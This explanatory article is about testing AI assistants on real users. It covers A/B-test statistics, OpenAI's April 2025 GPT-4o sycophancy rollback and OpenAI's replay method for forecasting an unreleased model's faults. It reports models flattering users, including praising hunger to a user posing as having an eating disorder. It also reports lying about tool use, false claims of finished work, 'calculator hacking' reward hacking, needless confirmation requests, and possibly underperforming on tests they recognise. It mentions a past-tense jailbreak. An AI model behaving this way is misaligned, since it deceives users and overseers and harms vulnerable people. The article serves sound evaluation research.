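# Testing AI alignment on real users without exposing them to harm

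## Why testing on real users is a problem

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT is a program that answers people in ordinary language. It is built on a language model, which has learned from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. Its developer then trains the model further to be helpful and follow certain rules. Alignment is how closely the assistant behaves as its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. The term applies to an assistant that someone consults about a rash, a divorce or a spreadsheet, though it also often comes up in discussions of machines that might one day escape human control.

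OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, publishes its intentions for its models in a document called the Model Spec, under which a model should be honest and take account of its own uncertainty. In real conversations, an assistant can fall short of this. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had language models read past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse and diagnose what the assistant had done wrong. One user had just felt a strong earthquake and asked where the epicentre was. The assistant relied on outdated sources and named a different earthquake, and when the user objected, it insisted that there was no evidence of a recent one in the area. Another user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete some data, in words that could mean either single cells or whole rows. The assistant's macro deleted whole rows and kept no backup. In a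 third conversation, the assistant helped a user with a plan to make a girl cry. This was what the user intended, but it broke the Model Spec, so the intentions of developers and users can conflict.

None of these failures is unusual, and a developer could easily have missed all of them before release. In the spreadsheet case, nothing looked wrong until the user ran the code.

### What laboratory tests miss

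Before releasing a model, developers run evaluations on it. An evaluation is a set of prompts (the messages a user might send) and a way to score the answers. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes three weaknesses of these tests.

Tests cover a narrow range of situations because somebody has to think of each one, and few people would think of the combination of an earthquake, an outdated web page and a frightened user. Even familiar dangers can be worded in unfamiliar ways. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, cites work in which researchers got past a model's safety training just by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

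The prompts are also unrepresentative. Developers write them by hand, generate them artificially, or choose them because they made an earlier model fail. Such prompts are useful for finding weak points, but they can't be used to measure the base rate, which is how often a behaviour or condition occurs in ordinary use. A model that fails on a third of the hardest prompts might fail one real user in a thousand or one in a million, and a developer deciding whether to release it would want to know which. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model is reliable. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as their more reliable counterparts.

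A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and change its behaviour. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that all twelve models examined could tell tests from real use well above chance. A model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it has concluded that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. It may also deliberately underperform on a test of ability. Recognising a test does not prove that a model changes its behaviour, but the possibility weakens any assurance based on test results alone.

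### The dilemma

Watching real people use the system would fix all three weaknesses. Their prompts are representative by definition and cover whatever people do, and the situation does not look like a test because the users are not testing the system. Sheahan says that some failures, the "unknown unknowns", inevitably appear only under the full range of real use.

Testing an AI system on real users reveals how it behaves by exposing them to that behaviour, good or bad, before anyone has established what it is. The problem is worse when the system can act as well as talk. Williams and colleagues point out that if an unreleased model is allowed to work directly on live computer systems during a test, the test itself can cause the leaks and damage it was meant to forecast.

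Internet companies routinely try out products on the public through A/B tests, in which they randomly give each user one of two versions and compare the two groups' reactions. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the product. *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) describes the practice at LinkedIn, which was then running more than 5,000 such experiments a year. Engineers first gave a new feature to a small percentage of users, then raised the percentage step by step if the results held up. An average experiment took four steps of about six days each.

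Starting with a small share of users limits how many people a bad version can reach, but it also limits what the test can reveal. If a fraction q of users gets the new version and the rest keep the old one, the variance of the measured difference (roughly, the amount of noise in it) is proportional to 1/[q(1 − q)], which is smallest at an even split. With 5% of users on the new version, the variance is more than five times as large as with 50%. Xu and colleagues give the example of a change that cuts revenue by 1%. A two-week test on 10% of users would be too weak to detect the loss, while a two-day test on 50% would detect it and lose less money. Similarly, if a new version harms users, a long test on a small share of them can harm more people than a short test on a larger share, and still fail to detect the harm.

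A/B tests also measure only what their designers count. An April 2025 update to ChatGPT did well with users in such a test but turned out to be sycophantic.

### The price of learning by exposure

We can calculate how many people a test on live users would harm. Suppose the current version of an assistant causes a particular harm to 1 user in 1,000 and, without the developer knowing, a new version causes the same harm to 2 in 1,000. How many people must use each version before the developer can detect the difference?

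The answer depends on two conventions, which Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, sets out. The significance level, usually 5%, is the risk of a false alarm: the chance of announcing a difference when there is none. Power, usually 80%, is the chance of noticing a difference that does exist. On the bell curve of random variation these choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.84. With p₁ for the old rate of harm and p₂ for the new one, the number of people in each group is

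n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁(1 − p₁) is 0.000999 and p₂(1 − p₂) is 0.001996, which add up to 0.002995. Dividing this by the squared difference, 0.000001, gives 2,995, and multiplying by 7.84 gives about 23,500 people per group. About 47 of the 23,500 people who receive the new version come to harm, twice as many as if they had kept the old version. The test that shows the developer that the harm has doubled therefore harms about 24 additional people.

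Other assumptions give other prices:

| Rate of harm, old and new version | People needed per group | Additional people who come to harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 per 1,000 | about 1,050 | about 10 |
| 1 and 2 per 1,000 | about 23,500 | about 24 |
| 1 and 1.1 per 1,000 | about 1.6 million | about 160 |
| 1 and 2 per 100,000 | about 2.4 million | about 24 |

Two of these rows have the same number of additional victims because both involve a doubling of the rate of harm. For rare harms, the number of additional victims is close to 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂)/(p₂ − p₁), which for any doubling is 7.84 × 3, or about 24. If the harm is rarer, the test needs more users to detect the doubling, but about the same number of additional people are harmed. A version that is slightly worse than the old one harms far more additional people before anyone can be sure it is worse than a version that is much worse.

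Twenty-four people are few compared with the number an untested release would reach. OpenAI told reporters that ChatGPT had passed 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* in December 2026, and one additional victim per 1,000 of them would make 1.2 million. This is a strong argument for testing before a general release, but it does not show that the test must take this form, and it is little comfort to the 24, who did not volunteer. The calculation behind the 24 also understates the difficulty of such a test. At 80% power, one test in five would miss the doubling, and someone has to count the harms, many of which happen after the user has closed the window. However, a developer who checks the results as they arrive, using statistical rules designed for repeated looks, can often stop early and spare some people, as many clinical trials do.

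*Who's in Charge?* (2026) covers 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Severe forms of the patterns it studied, including the potential to distort a user's view of reality, appeared in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user. These are signs of risk rather than counts of actual harm. Still, at these rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have roughly 76,000 a day with a severe potential to distort reality and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user.

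### When nothing goes wrong

Tests often find no failures. Such a result is limited evidence that the system is safe, and its strength can again be calculated.

Let p be the true chance of failure in a single trial, and let the trials be independent of one another. The chance that one trial passes without a failure is 1 − p, and the chance that n trials all do is (1 − p)ⁿ. Now ask how large p could be before a clean record became a surprise, taking a surprise to mean something with a chance below 5%. The borderline is

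(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. If n trials produce no failures, then, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths.

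If testers read 30,000 answers and find nothing wrong, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 10,000 failures daily. Very rare disasters are even harder to detect. Williams and colleagues mention a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A test of 1 million conversations would have only about a one in ten chance of including such a failure, and a developer would need about 30 million conversations without an incident to rule out that rate at the 95% level.

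Even these bounds hold only if the testers would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises anyone who sees a claim of "zero events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers searched, how many patients they studied and for how long. If the testers miss half of all failures, the upper bound doubles. The trials must also resemble ordinary use. Thirty thousand answers to laboratory prompts without a failure put an upper bound on the failure rate for laboratory prompts only, and a model that can recognise a test may fail at a different rate in ordinary use.

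### What a test can protect

A test can also wrong users without harming them. Users have an interest in their welfare, their privacy and their right to choose, and a test that protects one of these may not protect the others.

The 24 additional victims illustrate the risk to users' welfare, but testing can also threaten their privacy and their right to choose. Privacy is at stake whenever researchers or their software read what people wrote, which may be the most intimate thing they have told anyone that year. A study of old conversations exposes nobody to a new model, so it cannot harm anyone through the model's answers, but it depends entirely on private material. If a company silently gives half its users a new version that happens to be better than the old one, it does them no harm and may read nothing they wrote, but it denies them the choice of whether to take part in an experiment.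 The usual safeguard is informed consent, which means that people freely agree to take part after being told what the test involves and what it risks. Consent does not make a test safe, because people can agree to something that later hurts them.

Researchers have found several ways to learn about a system's behaviour with less exposure, and they often combine them:

- They can replace the user, so that a stored conversation, a simulated person or a paid reviewer receives the answer instead of somebody who needs it.
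- They can replace the setting, so that real people take part but a wrong answer costs them nothing.
- They can ask for consent, and admit only people who know that the system is on trial.
- They can supervise, with a qualified person watching who is able to step in.
- They can limit numbers and time, with few participants, short sessions and a rule for stopping that they fix in advance.

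## A live user test that approved a flattering model

In April 2025 OpenAI tested a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, on a small number of users, found that they liked it, and released it to everyone. Within days OpenAI withdrew the new version because it was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what pleased them at the expense of truth or their interests. OpenAI had launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to it over the following year, all aimed at its personality and helpfulness.

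Much of what outsiders know about the case comes from OpenAI. It published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in the week of the withdrawal, and a much fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, found the first account thin but likened the second to a good outage post-mortem, the report engineers write after a service fails. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, and parts of their account don't match OpenAI's.

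### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the update had improved both intelligence and personality. Users immediately complained that the assistant was calling them geniuses. When one of them mockingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, the assistant replied that the idea had potential. Other answers were dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations in praise of hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. OpenAI itself said the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

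Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation. A system prompt is quick to edit, but it affects a model's answers less than training does, so on Monday 28 April OpenAI began restoring the previous version of the model. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI had to keep the service stable. According to Fortune, Altman announced on Tuesday afternoon that all free users had the old version again and that paying users should get it later that day.

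ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a few days of general release exposed a huge number of people to the flattering model. The rollback protected people who opened ChatGPT on Wednesday, but it came too late for anyone who had already acted on the assistant's encouragement.

### What the reviewers saw

OpenAI had not skipped its checks. The update went through the usual sequence, which had four main parts:

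| Stage | What OpenAI looked at | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert "vibe checks" | The impressions of experienced staff who spent time talking with the model | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Help given to malicious users, and answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidates |
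| Small A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers, and patterns of use | Users liked it |

Only the safety evaluations could block a release by themselves, and they dealt mostly with users who wanted to do harm rather than well-meaning users whom the assistant misled. OpenAI did measure some misleading behaviour, such as deception and made-up facts, but mainly to track progress. It had no release test for sycophancy, although sycophancy was against its Model Spec and some of its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

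OpenAI therefore had to weigh good numbers against a few people's unease. It says it launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and that this was "the wrong call".

The two accounts disagree about how specific the concerns were. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries heard that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version, known internally as HH, too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees told them that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. They also place this check after the A/B test, whereas OpenAI lists it earlier. If the employees are right, staff had identified the fault as sycophancy before the release, and the company's problem was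 less in detecting it than in how much weight it gave a warning that wasn't backed by a metric.

### How the training produced flattery

The fault began with how OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI first trains a language model on examples of ideal answers. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety, agreement with the Model Spec and whether users like the answer. The weight given to each signal affects how the final model behaves.

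The April update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had reason to expect this to help, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI tested these changes one by one, and each looked beneficial. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

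Changes that are harmless separately can do this together, as some invented figures show. Suppose that the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give the candid answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has the rest, the totals are

candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w

flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w

The candid answer scores higher as long as w is below 0.375. Suppose w starts at 0.2 and two proposed changes each raise it by 0.1. With either change alone, w is 0.3 and the model still learns to be candid, but with both, w is 0.4 and the model learns to flatter. Testing the changes separately would therefore miss the problem.

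Ratings do not always favour flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (November 2026) re-examined three large collections of human judgements about answers. It found that the preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but that ties were common and the biggest margins often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. The pressure towards flattery depended on the subject, whether the user's claim was sound and how the ratings had been collected. This fits OpenAI's cautious wording that feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", and helps to explain why the ratings had looked safe to use.

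### Why the A/B test could not catch it

The A/B test measured whether people liked the new version and how they used it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Sycophancy makes people like an assistant more, so this fault looked like an improvement in the test. People may return every day because an assistant is useful or because nobody else agrees with them, and a count of returning users doesn't show which.

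Several experiments have since confirmed that approval and quality can diverge. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than the alternatives, even though such answers could impair their judgement. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave people assistants with different personas for everyday tasks. The "objective" persona stuck to accurate answers better under pressure, but people rated it less respectful and less satisfying than the others. The quality of people's finished writing did not differ detectably. The objective assistant would have lost an A/B test that measured satisfaction.

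Ratings from ordinary use show a similar pattern, with one exception. *Who's in Charge?* reports that conversations in which Claude might have distorted the user's beliefs, values or actions had a higher share of thumbs-up than conversations in general. The share was well below average where there were signs that the user's value judgements or actions had actually suffered, but above average where the user had come away with a distorted picture of reality. Someone who has come to believe a falsehood has no reason to press thumbs-down, unlike someone who regrets an action.

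Even when the people who are harmed complain, the majority's ratings can outweigh their complaints. In this invented example, two versions of an assistant are each tried by a separate group of 10,000 people, and each person rates one answer. Each group includes 300 people who are in a fragile state of mind and thinking of doing something reckless, such as stopping a medicine. The old version argues against the idea, while the new one praises it.

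| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up from the 9,700 other users | 6,790 (70%) | 7,178 (74%) |
| Thumbs-up from the 300 fragile users | 120 (40%) | 240 (80%) |
| All thumbs-up | 6,910 (69.1%) | 7,418 (74.2%) |
| Fragile users who come to harm | 3 | 30 |

The new version wins by 5.1 percentage points, about eight times the standard error (the typical size of a chance difference between groups this large), so an analyst would not doubt the result. Yet the new version harms ten times as many people, and the fragile users' approval adds to its lead. Even if all 300 of them had given it a thumbs-down, it would still have won with 7,178 approvals, or 71.8%.

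With m for the minority's share of users, the change in overall approval is

(1 − m) × (change among the others) + m × (change in the minority)

When m is 3%, the second term hardly matters. Adding more users would only make the wrong answer more certain. Counting harms among the same 20,000 people would have given the right answer, because chance would very rarely produce a difference as large as 30 against 3. This test had plenty of users but counted the wrong thing, whereas the difficulty in testing for rarer harms is finding enough users.

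OpenAI's test had two further weaknesses. One was that it used thumbs ratings as a measure, and these had also been a reward in training. A model trained to earn approval will tend to score well on approval whether or not its answers have improved, so a test can only correct a bad reward if it measures something else.

The other was that an A/B test compares a new version with the current one and does not show whether the current one is any good. GPT-4o's existing version, released in late March and known as GG, was also too flattering. Altman said as much during the episode, when he complained about "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI still restored GG because, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries explain, going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

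The test users liked HH, but the public quickly objected to it. The people who complained loudest may not have been typical, but how each group encountered the flattery probably mattered too. A rating applies to a single answer, and a single compliment is pleasant. Somebody who sees the assistant praise every idea, or compares answers with other people online, soon realises that the praise is worthless. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed online discussions in which users complained that if ChatGPT would validate any position, they could not tell which answers to believe. Others valued the validation and said it helped their mental health. OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and controlled trials have since provided evidence that early liking can fade over weeks.

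### What became of the promises

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception, unreliability and a bad personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its A/B tests and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In some cases, it would let interested users opt in to an "alpha" phase to try a model and give OpenAI feedback before launch.

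The promise to measure sycophancy produced the clearest results. For GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports an offline test on fixed messages that resembled real traffic and might draw out a flattering answer. The sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model, a drop of 64%. OpenAI then ran early A/B tests and, this time, measured sycophancy in a random sample of answers. It was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

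These are large improvements, though a model trained against a sycophancy score may learn to avoid the flattery the scorer recognises and keep subtler forms. The problem had not gone away by late 2026. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reported that some users found ChatGPT as flattering as ever, although the reporter's own five tests did not confirm this. A Stanford study covered by Губайловский in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* found that nearly half of the known weaknesses of language models had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but the tendency to agree with the user was one of three that had grown.

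It is harder to tell whether sycophancy alone would now stop a launch. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) describes an alignment test that GPT-6 Astra had to pass before the company's own staff could use it, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that internal use was restricted at first. But OpenAI introduced these controls because Astra was exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems and could act by itself. They are evidence that OpenAI will make a release wait for an alignment test, which it did not do in April 2025, but not that it would hold back a popular model because testers found it too agreeable.

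There is little public evidence of the opt-in alpha phase. In 2025 TestingCatalog noticed that a section labelled "alpha models" had briefly appeared in some users' menus, offering experimental agents that could operate a browser. In 2026 OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 only to organisations it had selected, rather than to volunteers under the scheme it had described a year earlier. It told individual users that they were not eligible and that there was no waitlist. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s next ChatGPT-5.6 upgrade may be too powerful to launch* reported that OpenAI had limited the preview at the request of the US government.

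OpenAI has done better at announcing its updates since April 2025, when, by its own admission, its release notes contained too little information. When it changed the default model in May 2026, it published both an announcement, *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), and a system card, which describes the model's safety tests.

OpenAI still has commercial reasons to watch user approval. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by year's end.

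### Did OpenAI need its users to find the fault?

OpenAI concluded that its evaluations "won't catch everything" and that real use helps it notice subtle problems, such as changes in tone. This conclusion has some merit, because the company had combined several changes without foreseeing their joint effect. People were also asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier, so tests designed around older habits would have missed some of what now mattered most.

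The argument is a weak defence of this particular release, however, because sycophancy was a known danger. Real users finally made the fault undeniable, but OpenAI could have found it without them. A researcher had described the risk in 2021, Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022, and OpenAI's own rules forbade sycophancy. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to serve people's well-being, calls sycophancy a predictable result of rewarding affirmation. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* objects that OpenAI went ahead with the release despite recognised issues, against both its Model Spec and its public commitment to rigorous measurement.

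Users also can't be relied on to detect flattery. They caught HH within two days because its flattery was absurd, but GG was less blatant and stayed in use. In March, Altman and other company leaders had received odd emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had, yet OpenAI was not then searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases do not show what HH did in its few days of general release, or that ChatGPT caused each crisis. But people in such a crisis are the least likely to report that the assistant is agreeing with them too much.

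A slower release would have limited the exposure. OpenAI went from a small test to all its users in two days, whereas the LinkedIn engineers described by Xu and colleagues typically took more than three weeks. If OpenAI had stopped at 5% of users, about 25 million people a week would still have had the new version, surely enough for complaints about its flattery to reach the company. But a pause helps only if someone reads the complaints and has the authority to act on them, because HH would probably have passed every step on ratings and daily use alone.

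The GPT-5 results suggest that a model can be tested for sycophancy without exposing any users to it. The offline test showed a 64% drop in sycophancy, and the live tests then showed drops of 69% and 75%. The offline test used messages that might provoke flattery, so it did not measure quite the same thing as the live tests, but both kinds of test showed drops of roughly the same size. To build the offline test, OpenAI needed to know what real people write to ChatGPT, but it did not need to send them the new model's answers. It has since developed a method of testing unreleased models by replaying past conversations.

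## Replaying past conversations with an unreleased model

OpenAI calls its replay method Deployment Simulation. OpenAI takes a past ChatGPT conversation, removes the assistant's last answer and has an unreleased model write a new one, which the user never sees. Software checks the new answer for faults. After a few hundred thousand replays, OpenAI can estimate how often the new model will misbehave with real people.

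Nobody relies on the new answers, so a larger replay takes only more computing time, whereas a larger A/B test exposes more people to the unreleased model. But a replay is useful only if the model's faults are about as common in it as in real use, which Williams and colleagues tested.

### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. OpenAI draws user messages at random from recent conversations with its current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and discards the rest. The part it keeps is the conversation prefix.
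2. The candidate model, which is finished enough to test but not yet public, writes the next answer in a setting as close as possible to the real ChatGPT.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has described before.
4. OpenAI adds any important discoveries to its list of known faults. For each fault it writes instructions for a grader, which here is another language model, and then freezes them. The share of new answers that the grader flags is the forecast.
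5. If OpenAI releases the model, it runs the same graders on real conversations and compares the results with the forecast.

This kind of forecast can turn out to be wrong, and the fifth step checks whether it did. Later events can't disprove a score on a conventional safety test in the same way, because the score isn't a prediction about ordinary use.

Suppose X is the candidate model and Y is the model that had the original conversations. The rate r(X → Y) is the share of X's answers with a given fault when X answers prefixes from Y's conversations, and r(X) is the same share in X's own conversations. For GPT-5.4, which followed GPT-5.2, the forecast of r(5.4) was r(5.4 → 5.2).

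The error of a forecast is the factor by which it misses. With r₁ for the forecast and r₂ for the real rate,

error = max(r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁)

If the real rate is 10 per 100,000 answers, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 are both off by a factor of 1.5. Measuring error as a ratio suits these data because some faults are more than a hundred times as common as others. To avoid dividing by zero when a fault never appears, Williams and colleagues calculate the rate for K faults in N answers as (K + ½)/(N + 1), so zero faults in 200,000 answers gives a rate of 0.25 per 100,000.

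### How good the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, of which about 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The graders looked for 20 faults. Eleven were types of forbidden content, such as help with violent crime, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

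Williams and colleagues compared replay with two forecasting methods that required fewer resources. One used "challenging prompts", real messages that had made earlier models misbehave, which OpenAI already consulted when deciding on releases. For the other, they assumed that every fault would be as common as in the previous model.

The challenging prompts covered nine kinds of forbidden content, which gave 27 comparisons over three changes of model. In 13 of these, the rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 cases, and the challenging prompts in 7. For example, when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, failures on the challenging prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, suggesting that the new model was worse. But the rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 answers in real use, and from 26.1 to 14.3 in replay.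 Replay's one wrong prediction was that sexual content would become rarer with GPT-5.2, when it became much more common.

The margin of 12 to 7 comes from only five of the 13 changes, the ones on which the two methods disagreed. Three of those five concerned extremism, where the failure rate on the challenging prompts stayed at zero and so gave no predicted direction. Over all 27 comparisons, replay was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

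Predicting a rate is harder than predicting whether it will rise or fall. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5. Predicted and actual rates were strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), but this mostly shows that replay can distinguish common faults from rare ones, which is also largely possible using the previous model's figures.

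For GPT-5.4, in fact, replay did not beat the assumption of no change. It came closer for 11 of the 20 faults, but its average score, which measures how surprising the real counts were under each forecast, was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if replay had no advantage at all, chance would still produce a result at least this favourable to it about two times in three. Some of the forecasts, per 100,000 answers, show how this happened:

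| Fault | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Lying about what tools did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
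| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

Replay correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. But it also predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would halve, and the rate rose. The score gives common faults the most weight, so this error and the one on calculator hacking outweighed the correct prediction.

The forecast's error on emotional reliance matters more than its small effect on the score suggests. Emotional reliance became two and a half times as common, while the forecast showed a slight fall. The list of 20 faults did not include sycophancy itself, and emotional reliance is among the closest of them to what went wrong with GPT-4o.

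Replay beat the assumption of no change for 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Developers most need to know about large changes. However, a developer doesn't learn which rates changed until after the release, and assuming no change is bound to do badly when the comparison includes only the faults that changed most.

OpenAI registered its first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before it released GPT-5.4. After the release, it made the replays more realistic and registered a revised set on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The figures above come from the revised set. The first set did not beat the challenging prompts by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.13), but the revised set did (p = 0.006). Williams and colleagues then corrected errors in the data for both comparisons, which brought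 the p-value to 0.047. They say this last result should not count as confirmation because they had already seen the outcomes.

### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model opens its web browser to do a sum and behaves as though it had run a search. Someone who asks what a holiday will cost might then believe the assistant has looked up the prices, when it has only added numbers. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns behaviour that earns reward in training without doing what its developers wanted. The fault first appeared in GPT-5.1.

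Williams and colleagues later used GPT-5.1 to replay GPT-5's past conversations, and found that their automated audit would have caught a new fault in GPT-5.1 before its release. A test written in advance could hardly have caught it, because nobody had thought of the behaviour. However, this is one success, achieved in hindsight, with a fairly common fault.

The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers calculated that any new fault occurring more than about once in 35,000 answers would almost certainly have appeared at least ten times in their sample of 700,000. They assumed that the audit never misses a fault that appears ten times, and the main evidence for this assumption is calculator hacking.

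Replay was much worse at predicting how common the fault would be in GPT-5.4. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2. A developer who trusted the forecast would have concluded that the problem had almost disappeared, when it had tripled. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

### Two sources of error

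A forecast can fail because the replay differs from the real ChatGPT, or because people write different things to the new model than they wrote to the old one. Once the new model has real conversations of its own, researchers can separate these causes by replaying it on those conversations as well:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first bracket measures the effect of the prefixes, since GPT-5.4 writes all the answers in the same replay environment. The second measures the effect of the environment, since all the prefixes come from GPT-5.4's own users. The two effects multiply, so they can cancel out. If the environment halves the rate of a fault and the prefixes double it, the forecast is exactly right by accident.

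The environment caused the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5. Calculator hacking had an error of 21, so the environment alone must have distorted the rate of that fault at least eightfold (21 / 2.5 ≈ 8). Williams and colleagues suspect the main reason was that they had run the model through different software than ChatGPT uses. They have since fixed this.

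Adding more replays reduces random noise but doesn't reduce this kind of error. Comparing one replay with another works better. If the environment multiplies the rate of a fault by the same factor k for the old model and the new one, k cancels out of the ratio of their rates. When OpenAI prepared GPT-5.6, it replayed both GPT-5.5 and the new model on GPT-5.5's conversations. It forecast about 30% fewer false claims of completed work and 10% less concealed uncertainty, and it saw no calculator hacking.

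The distortion cancels out only if it is the same for both models, which is doubtful when they use their tools differently. OpenAI also tested each change at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of tests, so it should expect about one false alarm for every ten faults whose rates have not changed. On replays of GPT-5.5's own conversations, the environment alone still produced a median error of 1.5.

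OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the replay software too much. When it published the GPT-5.6 results, GPT-5.4 was therefore the only model for which it had made blind ChatGPT forecasts and then compared them with real use. OpenAI says it will prioritize such checks in future. Without them, the forecasts are no easier to verify than ordinary test scores.

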